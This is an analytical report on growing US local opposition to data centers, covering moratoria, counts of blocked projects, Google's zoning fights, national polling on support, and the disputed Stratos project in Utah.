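A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on approving a type of project, usually to give officials time to write rules. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to adopt one for large data centers, stopping their construction for up to a year. By then, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay data centers, according to Hale. Six of those bills had failed, and Maine's governor, Janet Mills, had vetoed another that spring that would have imposed a statewide moratorium.

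Local moratoria are far more common. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 local bans and moratoria since 2023, the vast majority of them from 2026. By October, the broadcaster Scripps had counted nearly 500 towns, cities and counties with permanent bans or temporary pauses, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, counted at least 26 measures in California since June, but that tally also includes resolutions and measures that officials had only proposed.

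The moratoriums vary widely in length. The council in Memphis, Tennessee, split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium, then passed one of 135 days. Marshalltown, Iowa, chose four months. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium through June 2027. Boise, Idaho, adopted one in November that took effect immediately, although Greenwood reported that nobody had applied to build a very large data center there.

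In October, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, checked project by project how moratoria affected planned data centers. Areas with moratoria had about 21 GW of planned data centers, but the firm expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the planned projects were unaffected because they were outside the area a moratorium covered, already had the permit it would have blocked, or would not need that permit until the moratorium ended. SemiAnalysis projected that 38 GW of data centers would come online in 2027.

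This is the best evidence on moratoria because the analysts looked at individual sites. But it leaves out a pause by the state environmental regulator in Texas, and it can include only proposed projects. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a growing number of governments that restrict data centers before any company applies. If a developer avoids a county because of local news, there is no canceled project to count.

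### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, an initiative of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, reports the largest figures. It adds up the estimated value of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations that followed local pushback, so its numbers are much lower. A third tracker, Relae, counts projects that stopped.

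The table uses Data Center Watch (2025) and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) for the two quarters they cover, Fortune for the 2025 total, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026. The Heatmap Pro figures come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Fortune. Relae's count comes from Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026), and the value beside it comes from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

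| Period | Counted by | Outcome | Projects | Value or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Heatmap Pro | Canceled | 6 | – |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Canceled | at least 25 | 4.7 GW |
| Early 2026 (Q1) | Heatmap Pro | Canceled | more than 20 | – |
| Q2 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | – | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or stalled | at least 48 | $156 billion |
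| Q1 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| Q2 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Q3 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Opposition clearly grew between 2024 and early 2026, but it is less certain whether it is still growing. Relae's figure for the third quarter is double its previous one, but Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters. The number of opposition groups Data Center Watch tracks rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and then only to 843 by the second-quarter report. Because the trackers use different definitions, Relae's count of 16 projects cannot be used to continue either of the other two series.

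Delayed projects make up an unknown share of Data Center Watch's totals, and reports that cite the totals can easily count them as blocked. Uko (2026), for example, describes all of the second-quarter projects as blocked in the headline *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*. A few months' delay can be expensive for a developer, but the town still gets the data center. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline had only nine canceled projects in its database and found that most troubled projects were delayed instead, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

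Opposition also isn't the only cause of delays. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) trace a widely shared claim that half of the US capacity planned for 2026 would be late or canceled to a Bloomberg article about dependence on Chinese electrical parts. They dispute the figure and recommend checking each project's filings. The consultancy Carbon Direct studied 46 individual projects for *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) and considers opposition the main reason cancellations quadrupled in 2025. But all 46 were canceled, stalled or withdrawn, so the study cannot show how often projects survive similar opposition.

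These totals don't show how many blocked projects developers built somewhere else. Some developers do try another site, as O'Neill did when he proposed a data center in neighboring Plymouth Township before taking his plans to Upper Merion. In the main North American markets, data centers under construction reached a record 7,481 MW in the first half of 2026, up 25% in a year, according to figures from the property firm CBRE in Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). Opponents have made it harder to build in particular places, and probably slower and more expensive overall, but they haven't yet stopped the industry from growing.

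### Google's own disputes

Google lost its best-known local fight in Franklin Township, on the southeast side of Indianapolis. The company had asked the city to rezone about 468 acres of farmland for a data center campus, which WIBC reported as a $1 billion project. Neighbors objected for months to the power and water it would use. On 22 September 2025, the night of the final vote, hundreds of people filled the council's assembly room and two overflow rooms. Protesters outside chanted "We won't pay Google's bills", according to WRTV. Electricity costs were part of the reason these protesters opposed the project.

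The council never voted on the request. Councilor Michael-Paul Hart told residents in the overflow room that Google planned to withdraw it, and minutes later the company's lawyer, Joseph Calderon, confirmed this to loud cheers (WFYI, 2025). Google did not immediately give a reason, but the request would probably have failed, according to Axios' *Google pulls data center project amid opposition* (2025).

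Withdrawing let Google avoid a formal defeat and keep the option of returning. Filler, an organizer of the opposition, told supporters that zoning rules barred new petitions for the site for only three months and that someone would very likely try again. Calderon declined to discuss Google's next steps with Mirror Indy (2025). Two other councilors told the same outlet that they would consider a data center in their own districts, so at that point Google had lost only that site, not the whole city. The city has since become less welcoming. *Indy council advances pause on data centers* (Weddle, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the council advanced a moratorium for all of Marion County, though the Metropolitan Development Commission still had to approve it.

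Google made concessions before winning approval to build 1.7 million square feet of data center on more than 200 acres in a rural residential area of Hermantown, Minnesota, just outside Duluth. The city council planned to vote on 26 October 2026 but called off the meeting after two hours of chanting. It met again four days later, limited attendance to 85 people, heard four hours of public comment and approved the project unanimously shortly before midnight, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026).

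Google had cut the project from four buildings to three, capped their height at 33 feet and agreed to monitor nearby private wells. It had also dropped a request for up to $80 million in property tax breaks. The deal includes a $210 million decommissioning agreement in case Google abandons the site. One resident told the council that it had changed "as little as possible to legally say that you listened". Three lawsuits are pending, over the environmental review, the zoning process and the ownership of the land.

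$80 million is less than 0.05% of Google's planned capital spending this year. The delay probably matters more to the company. The council was hearing testimony on the project by early May, almost six months before the vote, and the lawsuits could delay construction further.

Fort Wayne, Indiana, already has a Google data center. In October 2026, its city council rejected a data center moratorium and failed to pass an ordinance creating a commission to study the effects of very large data centers (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council nixes data center moratorium*). So having a Google data center does not necessarily turn local officials against new ones.

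Google has also met resistance abroad. In August 2024, South Dublin County Council in Ireland refused permission for a new Google data center, citing insufficient grid capacity and too little renewable power on the site. The same year, an environmental court in Chile partly overturned approval of a Google data center in Santiago over its water use, and the company decided to redesign the cooling and reapply.

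The Irish and Chilean setbacks came before Google's first radiation tests for Suncatcher. The Indianapolis withdrawal came seven months after those tests, and the Hermantown dispute peaked after the first satellite was in orbit, so neither American case can explain why the project began.

### Jobs, taxes and national competition

Supporters of data centers usually cite construction jobs first, which is why the trades workers turned out in Westfield. Most of those jobs end when the building opens. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislative auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. They still judged the industry good for the state's economy, mainly because of the construction. A region can keep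 its electricians busy for years by approving one data center after another, but a single project in one town doesn't provide that much work.

The tax benefits of a data center depend on the terms that state and local governments offer. In Virginia's most established data center markets, the auditors found that the industry provided from less than 1% to 31% of local government revenue. A county at the top of that range can pay for schools with money that would otherwise come from homeowners. But states and cities also give up a lot of tax revenue to attract data centers. Virginia's sales tax exemption for the industry was worth $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

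Hermantown shows how much a town can gain by bargaining. The project should now bring the city about $3 million a year in property taxes. Google gave up a tax break worth as much as 27 years of that revenue, although some of it may have come out of taxes owed to other local governments. Google went ahead anyway, so the project was evidently worthwhile without the full subsidy.

The backers of the Westfield project estimated to BusinessWest (2021) that electricity makes up 50% to 60% of a data center's operating costs and property taxes only 10% to 15%. Those shares leave out the cost of the chips, so taxes are an even smaller part of what an AI company spends. The backers named local approvals as another main factor in where companies build. A town with a good site and a reliable permitting process may therefore have more to offer than its leaders think, and less reason to give up tax revenue.

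Supporters also argue that the United States must build quickly to stay ahead of China in AI. President Trump went further, saying communities that oppose data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", Uko reported. Local officials often decline to consider the national question. After the vote in Hermantown, council member John Geissler said it was "not about AI" but about a land use application.

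Local refusals so far seem mostly to affect where companies build data centers and how long it takes, not the total amount of computing in the country. If so, a town that turns down a data center has little effect on national AI capacity and mainly gives up its own share of the taxes and construction work. That would weaken the argument about China, which is strong only if refusals reduce national capacity.

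## What polls show about support for data centers

Most Americans oppose building an AI data center in their own community, and opposition has grown quickly since late 2025. The reasons are harder to establish, but they matter for Project Suncatcher because moving computers into orbit could satisfy someone who objects to noise or the loss of farmland, but not someone who objects to AI itself.

### The UMass Amherst poll

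On 14 September 2026, ten days before Google announced its test launch, the University of Massachusetts Amherst published a national poll. The pollsters asked people whether they "support or oppose the construction of an artificial intelligence data center", and specified that it would be "in your local community". The results below come from UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026).

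| Group | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 11% | 65% | 24% |
| Democrats | 7% | 76% | 17% |
| Independents | 5% | 67% | 27% |
| Republicans | 18% | 52% | 30% |

Nearly half of all respondents were strongly opposed, and only 5% were strongly in favor.

UMass released results from the survey in several batches. UMass Poll's *August 2026 National Poll* (2026) describes interviews with 1,000 respondents from 21 to 26 August and gives a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The pollsters matched respondents to a sample from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey by gender, age, race and education, then weighted the answers, partly by how people voted in 2024. This makes the sample resemble the country in those respects, but it can't correct for traits the pollsters didn't measure, such as how closely people follow news about AI.

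The margin of error is wider for smaller groups. UMass Poll (2026) included 341 Republicans, which implies a margin of about 6 points for them, but their opposition is still clear. Among Republicans who identify most strongly with Trump's MAGA movement, 42% were opposed and 25% were in favor, but this result is much less certain because the group has only about a hundred people.

### How quickly opinion changed

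Heatmap Pro has asked voters the same question four times in a year, which makes its polls especially useful for measuring change. In August 2025, 43% of voters supported a data center near them and 42% opposed one. Opposition reached 51% in February 2026 and 75% in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Embold Research ran the latest poll by text message from 8 to 13 August, with 2,045 registered voters. Strong support fell from 13% to 4% over the year, TechRadar (2026) reported.

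Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* (2026) called this a "massive collapse" in support, which is a fair description of the Heatmap Pro figures, since support must have dropped by at least 18 points. But in Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, support fell only from 33% to 27% between December 2025 and July 2026, while opposition rose from 42% to 63%. Most of the increase in opposition therefore matched a decline in the share of people without a firm view, not a decline in support.

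The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found a smaller rise, of 12 points to 61%, between early spring and early summer. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, drawn from a panel recruited by random sampling. Such panels are usually more reliable than those anyone can join, so the smaller figure deserves some weight. The rise also covers only about four months.

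The Pew Research Center asked more specific questions of a much larger sample, 10,548 adults, between 20 July and 9 August. In *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment*, Kennedy (2026) compares the answers with January's. The share who think data centers are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and for home energy costs from 38% to 50%. The largest change was in the share who think they are mostly bad for the quality of life nearby, which rose from 30% to 49%. Views of the benefits also worsened, with the share who think data centers are mostly bad for local jobs rising from 15% to 24%, and for local tax revenue from 12% to 21%. A majority would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area.

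Only 4% of Pew's respondents consider data centers mostly good for the environment, energy costs or nearby quality of life. On each of these questions, more than 40% took neither side, and many Americans remain unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) likewise reports that few people claim to know a lot about them. Opinion could still change a good deal, although so far people have mostly turned against data centers as they form a view.

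### How the wording changes the result

The table compares how people answered different questions in 2026. Besides the UMass and Emerson polls, it includes polls by RMG Research (Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters*, 2026), the consulting firm Milltown Partners (Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026, and KFGO), The Economist and YouGov (Draeger's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 2026), and Reuters and Ipsos (Volcovici and Lange).

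| Pollster | What people judged | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMG Research | A facility that powers high-speed internet, in their community | 49% | 40% |
| Milltown Partners | A data center near their home | 38% | 34% |
| Emerson | Data centers in or near their community | 27% | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov | A new data center in their community | 24% | 60% |
| UMass Amherst | An AI data center in their local community | 11% | 65% |
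| Economist/YouGov | Whether new data centers are good for the country | 22% | 48% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether building data centers rapidly is mainly good | 33% | 64% |

RMG's poll question in May did not mention AI and described data centers as supporting remote work, education, telehealth and streaming. About half of voters were in favor. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported a Gallup poll, published the same month, in which seven in ten Americans opposed a local AI data center and 48% of all Americans strongly opposed one. The two firms sampled different populations, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. RMG's question also listed several benefits and no drawbacks, so leaving out AI was not the only difference in wording.

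A poll by Milltown Partners, which advises leading AI labs, found the least local opposition of any poll in the table. But 49% of its respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers, and 16% opposed one.

Opposition in the UMass poll is close to Emerson's and YouGov's, but support is less than half as high. In the UMass poll, 24% of people were in the middle, compared with 10% in Emerson's, and some of that 24% might have expressed weak support if they had been required to choose a side. UMass's figure of 65% opposed is probably a better guide to public opinion than the 11% support in its headline.

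Offering a compromise in a poll can also reduce the shares who choose outright support or opposition. In July, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, gave 2,202 registered voters a choice of three views. Only 14% thought communities should support data centers outright, and 29% thought they should limit construction. The largest share, 42%, thought data centers bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules to protect residents. This middle option is easy to agree with and close to ARI's own position, but the result suggests that some people who oppose a data center in a yes-or-no poll would accept one on stricter terms.

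Asking about the country instead of the respondent's own community makes little difference. In the Economist/YouGov results, opposition is 12 points lower on the national question, but support is lower too. Part of that gap may exist because the national question let people choose "neither good nor bad", according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026). Support should be much higher on the national question if most opponents wanted data centers built somewhere else.

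Republicans may be more likely than other voters to support data centers in general but oppose them nearby. The Inquirer (2026) reported on a poll of 760 likely voters in Pennsylvania, conducted in August with The New York Times and Siena University. Six in ten voters did not want the United States to build data centers for AI, but just over half of Republicans wanted it to. In the UMass poll, just over half of Republicans nationwide opposed a data center in their own community.

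### Whether people object to the building or to AI

The UMass pollsters also asked respondents to explain their views in their own words, then sorted the answers with AI text analysis. The largest category was the environment and natural resources, at 28%, followed by land use and local disruption at 15%, distrust of AI and the AI industry at 13%, and utility bills and costs at 10%.

These are probably percentages of all respondents, not just of opponents. Alexander Theodoridis, a co-director of the poll, says the question asked people why they "feel the way they do", and supporters gave reasons as well. The four categories also add up to 66%, almost exactly the share of respondents who were opposed. If nearly all of these answers came from opponents, about 20% of opponents cited distrust of AI, rather than 13%, and about 43% cited the environment.

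Jesse Rhodes, another co-director, concludes that the opposition is mostly about specific local concerns and not a stand-in for fear of AI. But some of the environmental concerns are not local. Rhodes's examples include polluted fresh water and degraded farmland, which are local, and greater use of fossil fuels during climate change, which is global. The published 28% combines them. Electricity bills are not strictly local either, since data centers several states away can raise what a household in PJM's territory pays for capacity.

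Moving a data center to the next county would satisfy someone worried about noise or farmland, but it would do nothing about the climate and little about electricity bills. Moving it to orbit would also take its electricity demand off the grid, though building and launching the satellites would cause pollution. Neither move would address distrust of AI. So the UMass categories cannot be used to count how many opponents orbital computing would satisfy, even if the AI that sorted the answers made no mistakes. Some people also have more than one objection. For example, someone who resents losing river water to chatbots objects to both the water use and the chatbots.

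The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* probably has the best evidence for Rhodes's view. It reports that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points while Americans' broader views of AI remained stable, so growing hostility to AI can't easily explain the increase. Existing hostility to AI could still explain part of the earlier opposition, or people who already disliked AI may have only recently connected it to data centers.

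In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,000 people, from November 2025, 40% still supported a data center in their area and 32% opposed one. About two-thirds expected local electricity prices to rise, but concerns about quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). This fits the UMass result, in which relatively few people gave bills as their reason, and suggests that paying for grid upgrades would not be enough to win over most opponents.

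The main evidence against Rhodes comes from a survey of 2,007 adults in August by the polling firm Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF (2026) reports that a majority supported building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but that support fell and opposition rose when the purpose was training AI models. Support also fell for an office when it was for an AI laboratory, even though an office doesn't need a power plant or a cooling system. The expectation that AI data centers will be larger or use more water is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

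Other evidence that people oppose data centers because they oppose AI is weaker. Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home, which Axios presented as a sign of broader anger about AI. But people can have sensible reasons for not wanting a data center nearby without ever having lived near one, as they can with a landfill. *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI* (Bishop, 2026) reports that opponents across New England say they don't trust the AI industry, but people who organize against a project are often more ideological than neighbors who merely dislike it, so their reasons may not be typical.

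Party politics also seems to affect support for data centers. Support has dropped most among Democrats since January, according to Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), and Trump vocally supports data centers. Noise and water use don't obviously bother Democrats more than Republicans, so those concerns may not explain the difference.

Both explanations are probably partly right. People put up with noisy or ugly buildings when they value what happens inside, and many don't value AI enough to accept the local drawbacks. If so, putting data centers in orbit would remove many of the objections people give to pollsters, but many of those people would still distrust AI.

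### What people might do or accept

For *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 adults in May what they would consider doing about a local proposal. About 40% would sign a petition against it, 26% would speak against it at a public meeting and 20% would attend a protest, while 38% would do nothing. Fewer than 10% would speak or contact an official in support. These figures surely overstate what people do, since opposing a data center in a survey takes little effort. When the trades workers rallied in Westfield, a city of about 40,000, only about a dozen opponents turned up. The imbalance between the two sides may be more informative, since a council deciding on a project mostly hears from people who care enough to come.

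National polls can't show whether this opposition stops projects. They don't measure opinion in the town where a data center is proposed, and officials can approve a project that residents dislike, as Hermantown's council did with Google's data center.

A survey also cannot reproduce a real offer of money or jobs. Researchers at the University of Virginia asked non-supporters what tax rebate would persuade them to support a local data center. The median answer was $10,000, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, and about 200 people named $1 million. Paying $10,000 to each of Hermantown's roughly 10,000 residents would cost about $100 million, not much more than the $80 million tax break that Google gave up there. Respondents had good reason to name a high price, though they had no reason to expect anyone to pay it. If a company made a real offer, some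 might accept much less and others might be insulted.

Promises seem to increase support for data centers somewhat. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a poll which found that AI companies can weaken support for statewide moratoriums by committing to cover related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm. The Rainey Center tested arguments for data centers and found that the prospect of grid upgrades made 42% of voters more supportive. In a real dispute, voters would also hear from opponents and might not believe the company.

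Cleaner power may win over some opponents too. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for the advocacy group Climate Power, reports that voters are receptive to local data centers that run on clean energy. Climate Power wants more wind and solar, so it has an interest in this result. But if it is right, a company could answer some environmental objections with solar panels on the ground.

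### Opinion on data centers in orbit

At least one poll has asked about data centers in space. In May 2026, RMG told voters that Elon Musk had suggested building many there, and asked how likely it was that in ten years most data centers would be built in space rather than on Earth. The answers were 11% very likely, 31% somewhat likely, 26% not very likely and 19% not at all likely, with 13% unsure. About half of Republicans thought it likely and about half of Democrats thought it unlikely, according to Napolitan News Service (2026). Mentioning Musk may have contributed to that split.

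This question asks people what they expect to happen, and someone could expect orbital data centers while disliking the idea. To measure whether moving data centers to orbit would reduce opposition, a pollster could ask people who reject a local data center whether they would accept the same computing in space, and tell half of them that the computing is for AI.

Polling on space in general suggests that computing in orbit would get a mixed reception. In a Global Strategy Group survey of 1,000 voters in May, 69% were interested in space (Tomaswick, 2026, *How the American Public Really Feels About the Booming Space Economy*). But 57% worried about space debris, 62% were concerned that the benefits would go mainly to the wealthy, and only 13% wanted private companies to take the lead. The worry about who benefits resembles a common complaint about AI, and launching the computers would not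 resolve it.

For now, a company that wants more public support could also build in other countries. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) lists Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Indonesia among the countries most supportive of new data centers. National support doesn't guarantee a local permit or a grid connection, but a data center in any of these countries would be far easier to build and repair than one in orbit.

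## Kevin O'Leary's Stratos project in Utah

Stratos is a proposed AI data center in Box Elder County, in northwestern Utah, with its own gas-fired power plant. The investor behind it, Kevin O'Leary, stars in the television show *Shark Tank* and chairs the developer, O'Leary Digital. A month after the county approved the project, he agreed to give up half its land. The concession was smaller than it sounds, because reports often confuse land with electric power and O'Leary says he never meant to build a data center on most of the land he gave up.

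### Approval in ten days

The project area covered about 40,000 acres of private land, nearly three times the size of Manhattan according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that the project had three sites. One would hold the data center and a power plant of 7.5 to 9 GW, about double what all of Utah consumes. The other two might hold factories, shops and hotels.

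Instead of the county's usual planning process, the project went through the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body created in 2007 to support development near military bases, according to Utah Public Radio's *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project* (2026). The Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* says the undersecretary of the Air Force had asked MIDA to find places for independent energy and computing power.

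Draft minutes from MIDA (2026) show that its board took five unanimous votes on Stratos in about an hour on 24 April. The board adopted a plan for the area and standards that serve as the area's land-use code, then approved a development agreement. To keep the project competitive with other states, it also set the data center's energy tax at 0.5%, although it could have charged up to 6%. A committee chaired by MIDA, with most members recommended by the county, would review site plans.

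The plan needed the county's consent. On 4 May, hundreds of people protested at a meeting of the three-member county commission, which approved the project unanimously without taking public comment, according to *Critics call for more details about Stratos data center* (Knox, 2026). The commissioners had left the room and finished the meeting by video, Oil & Gas Watch reported. They obtained limits on noise and building height, and rules to keep the night sky dark.

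Commissioner Lee Perry later said that the county had little power to stop the plan because it had no rules for data centers and had never zoned much of its land, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. But the MIDA plan needed the county's consent, which the commissioners could have refused. Perhaps they feared that O'Leary would build on the unzoned land anyway, without the conditions they had negotiated.

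After these votes, Stratos still needed state permits for air pollution, drinking water and wastewater, and approval of its water rights, before construction could begin. But the board intended its standards to give the developer "vested rights", which generally let a developer keep building under the rules in force at the time of approval, even if officials later adopt stricter ones.

### What residents objected to

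Water was the main concern. The site is near the north end of the Great Salt Lake, which has shrunk badly, and the developers wanted to use water that a ranch had used for irrigation. In Utah, the state engineer must approve such a change, and anyone can file a protest for a $15 fee. The first application covered 1,900 acre-feet (about 620 million gallons) a year, according to Ars Technica.

Opponents filed thousands of protests against the water application. The developers withdrew it on 6 May, two days after the county vote, so the state engineer never ruled on the protests. The Standard-Examiner reported that the water was mostly for generating power with natural gas, not for cooling computers.

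Heat was a more unusual objection. A professor at Utah State University warned in May that the data center and its gas plant could raise nighttime temperatures nearby by more than 20 degrees. O'Leary's side and Governor Spencer Cox rejected the estimate as inaccurate. Ben Abbott, who runs the conservation group Grow the Flow, asked Knox why the developers hadn't released their own figures first. The question is fair because the gas plant would add its own heat to that of the computers, though the size of the effect at ground level is much harder to estimate.

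Residents also worried about air quality, wildlife, noise, the amount of land the project would occupy and their electricity bills. State officials had a good answer on bills, because the project would not use the grid, but a weaker one to complaints about secrecy. County commissioners had met twice about Stratos before the public heard of it, according to FOX 13's *O'Leary agrees to dramatically reduce Stratos Project data center footprint* (2026), and by late July the public still didn't know which company would use the data center.

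### How much O'Leary gave up

Utah Senate President Stuart Adams also chaired MIDA's board and had voted for Stratos in April. Around the start of June, while facing two challengers in a Republican primary, he wrote to O'Leary to demand a 75% cut in the project area, from 40,000 acres to about 10,000. *O'Leary agrees to cut Stratos data center area in half* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that O'Leary at first told The Salt Lake Tribune he wasn't backing down.

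On 4 June O'Leary gave way and agreed, in a letter quoted in the Daily Herald's *Changing the plan* (2026), to remove 19,430 acres around Locomotive Springs, next to a bird habitat, and a separate parcel of 620 acres. Together these make up 20,050 acres, half of the original area. Adams nevertheless said that the deal reduced the "overall effective size" by 75%, apparently because he also counted O'Leary's promise to keep most of the remaining land as open space, which would leave less than 10,000 acres for building.

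O'Leary told FOX 13 that the developers "never were going to put a data center" in the bird sanctuary. The governor's office had also said most of the original 40,000 acres would stay undeveloped. The cut therefore probably removed few buildings from the plan, though it could prevent O'Leary from expanding onto that land later.

The table shows how the published figures for land and power changed during 2026. The first row comes from MIDA's announcement in Utah Business (2026).

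| When | Whose figure | Land | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | MIDA | 40,000 acres | up to 7.5 GW |
| May | Box Elder County | 40,000 acres | 7.5 to 9 GW |
| Around 1 June | Adams's demand | 10,000 acres | – |
| 4 June | O'Leary's letter | about 20,000 acres | – |
| 10 August | Dina | – | 1 GW |
| 1 October | O'Leary Digital and others in the project | – | 1.5 GW in the first phase, perhaps 9 GW eventually |

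Dina presented the reduction from 9 GW to 1 GW as O'Leary's answer to Adams. But Adams had asked for a 75% cut in land, and a drop from 9 GW to 1 GW would be an 89% cut in power. In October, Paul Palandjian, chief executive of O'Leary Digital, gave a different account in KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*, saying the company would limit the first phase to 1.5 GW as part of changes that incorporated Cox's feedback from May. KSL added that people involved in the project still spoke of eventually reaching as much as 9 GW.

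KSL's account is probably more reliable because it is more recent and comes from the man running the company. Dina's figure of 1 GW may describe an early phase. There is no good evidence that O'Leary has given up the rest of the power plant. Even the first phase would be as large as 75 of the medium-sized data centers that Fortune described.

The cut in land does not appear to be legally binding either. O'Leary promised it in a letter to Adams, who said that "there must be written commitments in place". The area plan and the development agreement from April define the project, and MIDA would presumably have to amend at least one of them to make the cut binding. No such amendment appears in coverage through early December. In late July, MIDA told Knox that it was "paused on Stratos" out of respect for the lawsuits and an attempt to hold a referendum.

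O'Leary had begun to express regret by 5 June, when Ars Technica reported his comments to a local ABC station. His blunter admission that he had "really screwed this up" appears in Dina's report of 10 August. Both times he was talking about how he had handled the public, and he did not call the project itself a mistake.

### O'Leary's defense of the project

O'Leary argues that much of the opposition is based on false information. In his June letter, he blamed "incorrect assumptions" about land, water, heat, air quality and the timeline. He told FOX 13 that the data center itself would take up relatively little space. He also presents Stratos as part of a contest with China, which he says is adding power and data centers at an unprecedented pace.

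MIDA estimated that the county would receive at least $30 million a year in the project's first phase and about $108 million a year at full size. The developers also promised 2,000 permanent jobs. The typical data center that Virginia's auditors studied had about 50, but Stratos would be far larger, and the Daily Herald reported that its jobs estimate included the two sites for factories, shops and hotels. If opposition holds the project to its first phase, the county would miss out on most of the revenue.

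Palandjian promised that the finished project would consume less than 900,000 gallons of water a day on average, after recycling. That is about 1,000 acre-feet a year, roughly half of what the first application covered but about 40 times what the developers in Vineland, New Jersey, expect to use. The governor's office had compared the campus's water needs to those of a large office complex, which is reasonable for sealed cooling pipes that reuse the same fluid but misleading for a project that also includes a giant gas plant.

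A water right also limits how much its holder may use, and that limit can be much higher than the forecast. In July, according to Knox, the developers were seeking rights to more than 13,000 acre-feet, enough for 26,000 households. They said they would use less than the ranchers do now.

O'Leary has gone further and claimed that the project would send more water to the Great Salt Lake, according to *Kevin O’Leary again claims his data center project will send more water* (Banta, 2026). For this to be true, the data center would have to consume less water than the ranch does, and the saved water would have to reach the lake. Adams said that none of the water now used in the area flows there. He demanded that the developers treat any excess water and dedicate it to the lake, so the benefit depends on whether they deliver it.

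Palandjian also said that the company would publish its withdrawals every year under Utah's new reporting law, so that anyone could check them. But under that law, the state publishes only combined figures, and a data center can claim business confidentiality to keep its own numbers private. O'Leary Digital would have to release its figures voluntarily.

The state has also been slow to publish information about the project. Adams announced in early June that a central public website would carry project information and environmental analyses, but the state had not launched it by late July. The developers had their own site but had not committed to a schedule for updates.

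O'Leary's most damaging claim was that Chinese money was behind the opposition. Dina reported that he offered no evidence. Several opponents then sued him and Fox News for defamation, according to KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News*. It would be hard to prove that no foreign money reached any opponent, but foreign money isn't needed to explain the reaction in Box Elder County, where people living near a shrinking lake learned of a huge industrial project shortly before their commissioners approved it.

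### The project in December 2026

Opponents have taken the approvals to court. In *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights in data center*, Martin (2026) reports that in early June the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents sued the officials who approved the plan. Another group, Box Elder Accountability Referendum, petitioned to let voters overturn the county's decisions. The county refused the petitions, and the group appealed to a judge. In *O'Leary, Box Elder County ask for dismissal of lawsuit over citizen referendum*, Winslow (2026) reported in August that O'Leary and the county had asked the judge to dismiss the case.

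The dispute depends on whether the county's consent is "irrevocable" under state law and whether the commissioners' decisions were "administrative", according to Banta (2026), in *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*. The second point matters because voters can generally overturn new laws but not decisions that merely apply existing ones. The proposed vote did not make the November ballot, and the case was still pending in October. Even Mark Shepherd, who had proposed approving the county agreement at MIDA's April meeting, later said that officials should honor the opponents' wishes if their challenge goes ahead, according to KSL's *Data center backer says foes' wishes should be honored*.

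Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, lost their Republican primaries in June, and KSL reported that Stratos contributed to their defeat. Adams, who had voted for the project and also demanded that it be made smaller, lost his primary too. The issue probably mattered more in these primaries than in the November midterms because the incumbents had just approved a specific project.

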